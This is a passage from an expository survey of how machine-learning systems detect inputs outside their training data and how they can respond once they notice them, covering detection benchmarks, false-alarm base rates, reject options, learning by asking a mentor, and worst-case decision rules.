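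Even when the features do differ, a distance score can miss the difference because it also counts features that don't matter. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features most useful for detecting a particular collection of outliers, and the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others, and choosing them requires examples of the outliers. This illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem, since ordinary data don't show which differences will matter. Adding the probability and distance scores helped in some tests and not in others.

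### Ensembles and more data

Ensembles can also miss inputs that fall outside the model, even though their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to be high where data are lacking. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is about which listed class is right, and that it shrinks as ordinary data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the networks' weights would be settled and they would stop disagreeing, even about a boat or a bicycle. Their experiment on those three classes used a probability distribution over a network's last-layer weights instead of several separate networks. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single network.

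Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes the argument more precise. Suppose all the hospital's records come from adults, and a certain rash in children either always means measles or always means an allergy, with each possibility equally likely. A single diagnosed child would settle which it is, but more records of adults never would. Young proves for a simple case of this form that the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 1 bit however much data of the usual kind arrives. Yet if training works as intended, every network in the ensemble assigns 50 percent to each answer. Because the networks agree perfectly, the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty and 1 bit of noise.

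Young shows that in another common situation, where each network fits a fixed set of data exactly, disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights. An engineer can make it larger or smaller by changing the scale of those weights. The estimate is therefore part of the problem, because the disagreement meant to measure epistemic uncertainty can disappear while the uncertainty remains. A perfect measure would help with the rash, where both answers are on the list, but might not help with the 41st disease.

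Ensembles do a little better in practice than this suggests. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that wider networks disagreed less, on outliers as well as ordinary inputs, but that the AUROC slightly improved when the networks had trained on handwritten digits. AUROC depends only on how the inputs' scores rank, so it can improve even when disagreement falls on all of them. The paper also cites work in which detection deteriorated significantly for networks trained on small photographs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that the epistemic share of uncertainty was far smaller than the aleatoric share in nearly all the models it studied, which label the parts of an image, though the gap was smaller for ensembles.

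### Rare is not the same as foreign

Generative models avoid the reliance on classes, but they have a different gap. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input *x* comes from outside depends on the ratio

p(x | outside) / p(x).

A component could test whether an input falls outside the model by computing a likelihood ratio. The denominator is the probability of the input under the model, which a generative model can supply. The numerator is the probability of the input under the catch-all hypothesis that it came from something outside the model. That hypothesis does not specify this probability, and ordinary data do not supply it.

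Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with single numbers. Ordinary inputs vary around 0 and outliers around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary numbers gives high alarm scores to anything far from 0 in either direction, and has an AUROC of about 0.86. But the outliers lie mostly to the right, so a score that rises with the number does better, at about 0.92. A model that wrongly placed the ordinary numbers far to the left would produce that better ranking. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in ImageNet features, where deliberately worsening a model's fit to ordinary data steadily improved its detection of outliers.

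The level of detail a model tracks also matters. Suppose a collection has as many cats as dogs, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model that tracks individual breeds will rate a typical dog as 100 times rarer than a typical cat, which is useless for someone who wants to detect horses. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that generative models can give outliers a higher likelihood than the data they trained on. Newer designs have not removed the problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, detected photographs of plants and animals as outliers fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

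### Training with examples of outliers

If the missing ingredient is information about the outside, engineers can try to supply some. In outlier exposure, they train the classifier on ordinary inputs with their correct labels and on sample outliers with a target of equal probability for every class. The training minimises

average loss on ordinary inputs + α × average loss on sample outliers,

where the loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the target and α sets the weight of the second part. A well-trained network then gives ordinary inputs a high top probability and inputs like the sample outliers a low one.

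Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs that served as sample outliers. It also reduced accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of the original ten classes by over 10 percent compared with ordinary training. A hospital triage program trained this way might be less accurate for influenza patients whose readings came from a new brand of thermometer. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that the sample outliers determine where the boundary between ordinary and foreign inputs falls, which may be the wrong place for the outliers that turn up in use.

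A more direct approach is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". A network with *K* ordinary classes gets one more output, and the alarm score is the probability of that extra class. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had learned to use the extra class for roughly cups, skyscrapers and similar things.

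The extra class can still be useful when an engineer can roughly predict the kind of surprise. A car maker could collect thousands of photographs of fallen cargo, and a detector trained on mattresses and ladders might well recognise a sofa, though it would help much less with a flooded road.

### What broad pretraining adds

The main reply to Li and colleagues is that networks no longer have to learn about cats from three classes. A network pretrained on a large part of the internet's images has probably learned features that separate cats from dogs, and thousands of other things. Their own results support this. On the hardest of their three collections, the highest-probability score missed 83 percent of outliers with a small network trained only on ImageNet and 56 percent with the largest pretrained one. They also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both ordinary images and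 outliers, to estimate how well any detector could do with the same features. With the largest network, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below perfect, and the ordinary detectors did considerably worse.

Part of the gain comes from pretraining on images much like the outliers. Li and colleagues treat this as an edge case, but for an engineer it may be the main benefit. If photographs of sofas on roads already exist, a network trained on them will have useful features when a car encounters a sofa on the road. Pretraining helps less with things that nobody has photographed.

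Other tests show that ordinary detectors can do quite well if the test is sound. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326, worse than chance, for a detector that was supposed to pick out memos from other documents. The network's training documents had included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911, and plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937. Across 19 clean settings, however, no detector fitted only to ordinary data matched a simple classifier given labelled outliers, which told outliers from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. The features therefore contained the information, but the detectors had no way of finding the relevant part.

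Language offers a way to supply some of it. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns both images and words into lists of numbers that one can compare. A detector can therefore compare a photograph with the names of the ordinary classes and also with a large set *W* of unrelated words. If *z* stands for the photograph, r_w for a word and τ for a constant, the alarm score is

Σ exp(z · r_w / τ) over the words in *W*, divided by the same sum over *W* and the ordinary class names together.

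A component could use an "anything else" class made from a dictionary. Driving software with no category for furniture could still find that an object matches "sofa" better than "car" or "cyclist".

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared several such detectors on ImageNet. For outliers very different from the ordinary classes, a score based only on the class names missed 69 percent at the usual threshold, and adding 10,000 words other than the class names cut this to 24 percent. Their own method, which also adjusts the comparison points as unlabelled images arrive, missed 13 percent, with an AUROC of 0.977. For outliers that closely resemble ordinary classes, the three methods missed 79, 69 and 53 percent. The best of them had a fairly high AUROC of 0.858 despite missing more than half of these outliers.

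This answers much of the criticism, because the outside words supply the kind of information that ordinary data lack. The approach still relies on outliers resembling something that has a name, and the adjustment can help with a new kind of outlier only after some have arrived. A more capable language model may not add much either. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) used a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images, and gained less than one percentage point over an earlier method in tests on ImageNet.

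### Asking what is odd about a scene

An input can be surprising even when every object in it is familiar. Driving software has categories for trucks and traffic lights, but if a truck is carrying traffic lights, obeying them would be dangerous. Vision-language models offer a more direct way to notice such cases, because they can answer questions about images, including whether anything is out of place.

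*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 32 models could spot the odd scenes among 100 road photographs, half of which were odd. GPT-5 caught 77 percent of the odd scenes and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70 percent, but each took about 25 seconds or more per image. Having a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather before giving a verdict helped, and raised the share caught by an older Gemini model from 62 to 90 percent.

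They then trained a small open model on thousands of labelled scenes. It caught 91 percent of the odd scenes, with an accuracy of 94 percent, in under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to use in a car. But the training scenes came from the same collection as the test scenes, so the model is much like a classifier with an extra class for oddities and good examples of that class. The keyboard-and-porcupine result is a reason to doubt that it would do as well with a new kind of oddity.

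A monitor can also check the car's response rather than the scene. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to judge from part of a video whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compared that answer with what the car did. In one clip, a billboard over a motorway shows a stop sign, and the car brakes from about 45 miles per hour to a halt. The model's answer was that the car should continue because a picture of a stop sign does not require it to stop, so the monitor flagged the car's response.

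On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77 percent of wrong responses, against 54 percent when the same model judged the video in a single step, but false alarms rose from 7 to 12 percent. When people had marked the moment of decision, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases where the car ignored a real hazard, which is the more dangerous mistake. The median delay of nearly 47 seconds would also make it too slow for emergency braking, though not for reviewing recordings.

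Detectors do much worse when the unusual thing is how people relate to each other. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) tested 11 existing detectors on mostly simulated scenes, such as a child running away from a parent or a thief snatching a bag. None had an AUROC above 0.572. A small vision-language model, asked whether individual frames showed anything dangerous or unusual, flagged every frame, normal or not. This is hard to judge from a single frame, where a child running from a parent can look much like one running towards her. A larger model with access to the whole video might do better.

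Vision-language models also have gaps. *OODBench* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from about 87 percent on ordinary images to 59 percent on the hardest unusual ones. This kind of monitor can therefore miss the scenes it is meant to catch, although its much broader training means it will often succeed where the driving software fails.

### When out-of-model inputs are rare

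Many of these tests contain about as many out-of-model inputs as ordinary ones, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-model, and that a detector catches 95 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are out-of-model and the detector catches 95. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, are real.

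The last column below repeats this calculation for some of the published results, still assuming 1 out-of-model input in 1,000.

| Detector | Outliers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, average of 14 networks (Li and colleagues) | 33.5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Images matched with words, similar outliers (Hu and colleagues) | 47% | 5% | 0.9% |
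| Images matched with words, dissimilar outliers (Hu and colleagues) | 87% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Small model trained on odd road scenes (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 91% | about 3% | 2.8% |
| Monitor of the car's response (Adejumo and colleagues) | 77% | 12% | 0.6% |

In Brusnicki and colleagues' test, where half the scenes were odd, 97 percent of the trained model's alarms were real. If odd scenes were as rare as assumed here, less than 3 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real. Real traffic may cause fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because the ordinary scenes in such tests are often chosen to be confusing.

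The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how rare outliers are. With the hospital's estimate of 0.5 percent for unlisted diseases, about 9 percent of the first detector's alarms would be real. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs were an outlier, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 1,000 to make half the alarms real, and raising the threshold that far would usually make the detector miss many more outliers. A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors might each catch 95 percent of outliers and raise false alarms on 5 percent of other inputs. If their errors were independent and the system reacted only when both raised an alarm, about 27 percent of its alarms would be real at the same 1 in 1,000 rate. Detectors that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

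Whether it is good enough for 2 percent of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after each alarm. A doctor who spends a minute on each flagged patient would see about 50 patients to find one with an unlisted disease, which might be worth the time. A car that checked the road once a second with a 5 percent false alarm rate would average three false alarms a minute, and it could not pull over for each one.

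## What should the system do once it has noticed?

A system that has raised an alarm can decline to answer, ask someone for help, choose a cautious action on its own, or fall back on a simple rule. Declining requires the least of the system, which only has to compare the downsides of answering with those of passing the case on.

### Declining to answer

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs the hospital 100, a correct one costs nothing and a referral to a doctor costs 5. If the most probable disease on the triage program's list has probability *p*, giving that diagnosis costs 100(1 − *p*) on average. A referral is cheaper whenever

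100(1 − p) > 5, which means p < 0.95.

This is Chow's rule. As *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recounts, C. K. Chow derived it in 1957.

The 95 percent threshold treats all wrong diagnoses as equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose a patient has influenza with probability 99 percent and meningitis with probability 1 percent. Missing meningitis has a loss of 1,000, treating influenza as meningitis has a loss of 20, and referring the patient has a loss of 5. The expected loss is 10 for answering "influenza" and 19.8 for answering "meningitis", so the program should refer the patient even though it is 99 percent sure of influenza.

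A hospital that cannot put a referral and a wrong diagnosis on the same scale could instead cap the error rate among the patients the program diagnoses, or fix the share of patients it has to diagnose. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule in all these cases is to refer the patients whose expected loss from an error is above some threshold. If the doctors have time for 100 of every 2,000 patients, they should see the 100 with the highest expected loss.

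All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes do better. If the program's probabilities for measles are too high, for example, the hospital could require 98 percent for measles and keep 95 percent for everything else. The hospital can work out the measles threshold from the records of past measles patients, but it has no such records for a disease that isn't on the list.

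The rule can fail badly when the patient might have an unlisted disease. The program gives disease 7 a probability of 96 percent, which is above the 95 percent threshold, so under Chow's rule the patient gets that diagnosis. But that probability assumes the disease is one of the 40. If the patient has an unlisted disease with probability *u*, the diagnosis is right with probability 0.96(1 − *u*), which falls below 0.95 if *u* is 1.3 percent. The earlier calculation for this patient put *u* anywhere from 0.02 percent to 95 percent. At 95 percent, the diagnosis would be right about one time in 20, and its average cost would be about 95, while the program would calculate a cost of 4.

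Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give an extreme example in which all the listed classes are equally likely. With 40 diseases, the program would give each 2.5 percent whether the chance of an unlisted disease was 1 percent or 99 percent, so no threshold on the top probability could separate the two cases. They also prove that when exactly one class is missing from the list, the best rule is to reject an input when its top listed probability is too high compared with the true one, which is almost the reverse of Chow's rule. This works because rescaling inflates the listed probabilities by a factor of 1/(1 − *u*), so a large inflation is a sign that something is missing.

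Their corrected rule rejects an input *x* when

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − max p) + c_out × p(x | outside) / p(x | inside) > c_in.

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting an ordinary input and c_out is the penalty for accepting an outlier. The first term comes from Chow's rule. The second contains the likelihood ratio, which cannot be estimated from ordinary data alone, so Narasimhan and colleagues either replace it with an existing detector's score or estimate it from an unlabelled mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers. The quality of the detector therefore limits how well the rule works.

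Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the two grounds for abstaining ambiguity and novelty. They point out that a model that has learned only how labels depend on inputs can detect ambiguity but has no information about novelty. The hospital would benefit if the program reported which applied, because a patient who falls between two listed diseases may need only another blood test, while one whose disease is missing from the list may need a specialist.

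### Asking for help and learning from the answer

Abstaining does not improve the program, so the tenth patient with a new disease needs a doctor as much as the first did. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that learns from the help it gets. At each step, the system sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor could be a doctor who oversees the program or a driver who can take over a car.

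Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that the learner can recover from any single mistake, so it can try everything and keep what works. If some mistakes are irreparable, an agent on its own has no safe way to find out whether an action it has never tried would turn out very well or be fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from what it has seen.

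In the 2024 model, the payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given the input xₜ, the action yₜ and no catastrophe so far. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs. A product is much less forgiving than an average. If every payoff is 0.9999, the average looks excellent, but after 10,000 steps the agent has only a 37 percent chance of having avoided catastrophe. The agent's regret after *T* steps is

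(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The aim is for both this total and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as *T* grows. The agent knows *T* in advance and can set its caution accordingly. It never observes a payoff, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was.

To learn anything from an answer, the agent has to be able to apply it to other inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input *x*, there is a number *L* such that for any two inputs *x* and *x′*

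|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

So copying the mentor's action from a similar case adds little risk. If *L* is 0.02 per degree of fever, and the mentor has shown what to do for a patient at 38.5 degrees, then doing the same for an otherwise identical patient at 39 degrees changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.01. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it needs to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

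Even with this assumption, the paper's first theorem shows that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero. This means there are situations where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and which one is safe varies from section to section with no pattern. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to learn about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least nine-tenths of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk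 of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

Few real mentors would switch back and forth 10,000 times as a patient's temperature rose. The positive theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension and the inputs not to be too concentrated in any small region. The other lets an adversary choose the inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. In both versions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor go to zero.

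The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the mentor's answer. This limits how many mistakes it makes. Before following a policy, it also checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the same action for a nearby input, and queries the mentor if not. This second check is in effect a novelty detector, and it limits how much harm any one mistake can do. The algorithm needs both parts because either many small risks or a single large one could lead to catastrophe.

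In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in a world where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They compare the rewards of the agent and the mentor when each starts from the same state and chooses its own actions. This matters because some earlier definitions of regret judged an agent only by what it did in the situations it reached. An agent that had chosen Hell would pass that test, since every action there is equally bad.

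The proof goes through three steps:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm that sees the correct action every time becomes one that sees it only when it asks, at random.
2. Adding the rule "ask if the situation is unfamiliar" turns this into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in all the cases covered by the assumptions also earns nearly as much as the mentor, because its path rarely leads anywhere the mentor's would not. Its total regret in reward is at most *T* + 1 times its regret in avoiding catastrophe.

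As a result, the average regret per step and the rate of asking both approach zero. They may do so very slowly. If each situation is described by *n* numbers, the bound on the rate of asking shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

Ignoring constants, after a million steps this is about 3 percent when *n* is 1 and 53 percent when *n* is 10. When *n* is 10, getting down to 10 percent would take 10²² steps. These figures are upper bounds, so an agent might ask much less often in practice, and the paper suggests that starting with recorded examples could help a great deal. It also says that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

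The largest gap between the theorem and a real system is the measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues compare computing it perfectly to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. In their example, a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray is usually about as risky as a 3-millimetre one. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the measure would have to place them far apart. An unlisted disease with the same readings as influenza would be at distance zero from it, so the agent would not ask. That case would not disprove the theorem, because the theorem's assumption would be false, but the theorem would not protect the patient.

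The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that matches a doctor who has never heard of the new disease will make the same mistakes as that doctor. The model also assumes that the mentor answers every question immediately, but real helpers can be overloaded.

### Choosing the best worst case

Sometimes there is nobody to ask, or no time to ask, and the system must act even though it can't tell which of several models is true. One option is the maximin rule, under which the system works out each action's worst expected result under any of the models and chooses the action whose worst result is best.

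In this example, a hospital cannot identify a patient's illness. The table shows an invented score out of 100 for each action under three models of the illness.

| Action | Mild | Contagious | Bacterial | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Side room | 80 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong antibiotic | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 |

Maximin picks the side room, which scores at least 50 whatever the illness is. A Bayesian who gave the mild model a probability of 90 percent and the others 5 percent each would send the patient home, because that has an expected score of 91, compared with 78 for the side room. If the three models were given equal probabilities, the Bayesian would choose the side room too.

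The rule also works with partial knowledge. Suppose the hospital knows that the illness is mild with probability at least *m*, but knows nothing about how the remaining probability is divided. Its beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, which theorists call a credal set, and the value of an action is its lowest expected score over the set. Sending the patient home is worth 100*m* and the side room is worth 50 + 30*m*, so sending the patient home is better once *m* is above about 71 percent.

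The rule's choice therefore depends on the false alarm rate. If only 2 percent of alarms are real and the other patients all have mild illnesses, then *m* is 98 percent and even a hospital using maximin would send flagged patients home, because that scores 98 points and the side room scores 79.4. The side room would be the better choice only if an outbreak scored below about −930 instead of 0, which it might for some infections.

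The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989, much as Savage had done for expected utility. Their axioms allow a pattern of choice that Savage's axioms forbid. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because red and black would each have to be less than 50 percent likely. Someone who thinks the share of red balls is between 30 and 70 percent, and judges each bet by its worst case, gives either bet on the second urn a 30 percent chance of winning and so prefers the first urn.

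### Learning when the hypotheses are incomplete

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, applies this idea to learning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for everything that could happen, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe fairly well its own movements and the objects it handles, but people's behaviour may fit only a broad set of possibilities. The paper also mentions a driverless car, where unknown objects can come into sensor range and the kinds of object vary by day and place.

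A hypothesis can remain true even when something happens that it did not specifically predict. If it only limits how large and fast the objects on a road are, it can still be true when someone drops a sofa there, whereas a hypothesis that predicts exactly which objects appear would be false. A car using the looser hypothesis still would not recognise the sofa, but it could choose a speed that is safe for anything within those limits.

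A plan can be best overall because a good result in one case makes up for a poor result in another. If the agent updates such beliefs by simply discarding the cases that did not happen, a different model may become the worst one, and the agent may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore carries forward the value the plan would have had in the discarded cases, as a constant added to each model's score.

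Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned the idea into a learning problem that mathematicians can analyse. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and finds out about their results only by trying them. Here an adversary first picks one hypothesis *h* from a known collection and keeps it secret. In each round the learner chooses an option, and the adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that *h* allows for it. The regret after *T* rounds is

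T × V − (expected total reward),

where *V* is the best worst-case reward per round that someone who knew *h* could guarantee.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a learner for one family of these problems that runs in polynomial time and has a regret of roughly √*T* over *T* rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√*T*. The learner starts with a narrow estimate of which average outcomes are possible and picks the option whose worst result within that estimate is best. It repeats that option as long as the results fit the estimate. This check is in effect a novelty detector. When the average result falls too far outside the estimate, the learner widens the estimate, which makes its model of the world less specific, and chooses again. It needs to widen the estimate only a small number of times, and that number grows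 with the logarithm of *T*.

The family is narrow, since rewards have to be linear and both the options and the outcomes have to form a ball in the geometric sense. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, which is a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions. Finding the best option is then hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis.

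The learner's mistakes also have to be tolerable, because it learns by trying options. A regret of √*T* over 10,000 rounds is on the order of 100 rounds' worth of reward. That may be acceptable for an investment program, but not for an agent that faces the Heaven or Hell problem.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In their main test, an agent chooses between two options, one with a 70 percent chance of giving 1 point and the other with a 30 percent chance. In some worlds, the 70 percent option also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that they are in one of these risky worlds, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both kinds of world without giving them probabilities.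 The table shows the results for the agents that always choose the option they currently rate highest.

| Worlds and agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky, infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky, infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky, Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

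The cautious agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. The cautious agent also had a great deal of help in the test, because its hypotheses already included the possibility of a trap, without which it would have had no reason to be cautious.

### Pessimism about events that have never happened

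Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter tried to deal with that problem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its models of the world by their probability given the evidence, then adds them to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability passes a chosen level, β. It judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any model in the set. A higher β brings in less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent defers to a mentor when its own best plan looks worse than what it expects from the mentor.

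They prove that, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an unprecedented event of the kinds the theorem covers. The designers do not have to specify which events worry them. They also prove that the agent's performance comes to at least match the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

The first result works because past data cannot rule out bad consequences from something that has never happened. For any such event that is fairly simple, the agent's collection includes a model that fits the past perfectly and in which rewards drop to the minimum once the event occurs. If β is high enough, that model stays in the set, and the agent avoids the event without needing to know whether it is harmful.

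This comes closer than anything else in this section to a general way of handling surprises, but its conditions are demanding. The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, so it covers events the agent has never seen but not worlds it can't represent. Plaut and colleagues note that Bayesian methods of this kind are also intractable in complex environments, and no computer could run this idealized agent in full. The second result compares the agent with the mentor only from the situation the agent has already reached, so ending up in Hell doesn't count against the agent. Avoiding everything unprecedented would also keep an agent from finding a new cure unless the mentor tried it first.

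### Does worst-case choice lead to paralysis?

The usual objection to worst-case rules is that almost any action could end in disaster. The economist John Harsanyi raised it against the philosopher John Rawls in 1975. In his example, someone has to choose between a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago, but getting to Chicago means taking a plane, which might crash. A person who looked only at the worst outcome would have to take the dull job.

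Credal sets resolve this particular example. If every distribution in the set gives a crash a probability of at most one in a million, the possibility of a crash lowers the expected value of flying only slightly, and the traveller goes to Chicago. The rule uses the worst probabilities in the set rather than assuming the worst imaginable outcome.

The objection comes back when nobody can limit the probabilities, as is usual with out-of-model inputs, because the choice then depends entirely on which models someone thought to include. The hospital could add a fourth model to its table, in which patients with the new illness collapse suddenly and staff don't notice if the patient is in a side room. Under this model the side room scores 10, sending the patient home 0 and the antibiotic 40. The worst cases are now 10, 0 and 30, so under the rule the hospital should give everyone the antibiotic.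 If it adds a fifth model in which all three actions are fatal and score 0, the rule no longer favours any of them.

Aryal and colleagues point out in defence that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior too, and that a set of distributions is a weaker commitment than a single one. In their example, one option pays off with a probability between 30 and 70 percent and another between 40 and 80 percent. Maximin picks the second option, while a Bayesian has to choose a prior first and could end up with either. But they concede that a uniform prior also leads to the second option. Maximin is also especially sensitive to the edge of the set, because the worst case lies there. A far-fetched model with a prior probability of 0.1 percent would barely affect a Bayesian's average, but it can determine the whole decision when the models in the set have no probabilities attached.

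In the same example, the maximin agent would stick with the second option for ever, even if the first kept giving higher rewards. That is right if an adversary is setting a trap, but otherwise the agent gives up reward for nothing. Appel and Kosoy address this with a learner that can hold several hypotheses that are true at once, some more specific than others. For example, it may be true both that other drivers can do anything physics permits and that they nearly always keep to their lanes. Any learner with low regret on every hypothesis gets an average reward at least about as high as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So it benefits when the world is not hostile, provided someone has included a suitable specific hypothesis. If drivers start to swerve, only the broad hypothesis remains true, and the guarantee drops to whatever that one supports.

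This seems a good answer to the objection that the system would be paralyzed, at least where the learner can survive its mistakes. But someone still has to choose the set, just as someone has to choose a detector's assumptions.

### Simple rules

Maximin still needs a list of models and a score for each action under each of them. A simple rule such as "divide the money equally" needs neither, and in some conditions it beats methods that use much more information.

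The best-known case comes from investment. To find the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk, an investor has to estimate the expected return of every asset and how all the returns vary together. With 25 assets, that means estimating 350 numbers. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 such methods against dividing the money equally among the assets, using seven sets of market data. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on data it had not been fitted to. They calculated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal division with 25 assets.

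The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer sees this as an example of a general pattern. He argues that optimising suits small worlds in Savage's sense, where people know the options and the probabilities, and that simple rules, or heuristics, often do better under uncertainty. He and Henry Brighton cite a study of how shops and airlines predict which customers will buy again. Managers looked only at whether a customer had bought anything in the past nine months or so. This rule was right for 83 percent of a clothing retailer's customers, compared with 75 percent for a standard statistical model. For an airline the figures were 77 and 74 percent, and for an online music shop the two methods tied.

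The explanation is a standard result in statistics. For predictions from a limited sample,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains when predictions are averaged over many samples, and variance is how much the predictions change from sample to sample. A simple rule may have a large bias but has little or no variance, because it hardly uses the sample. A flexible method has less bias and more variance.

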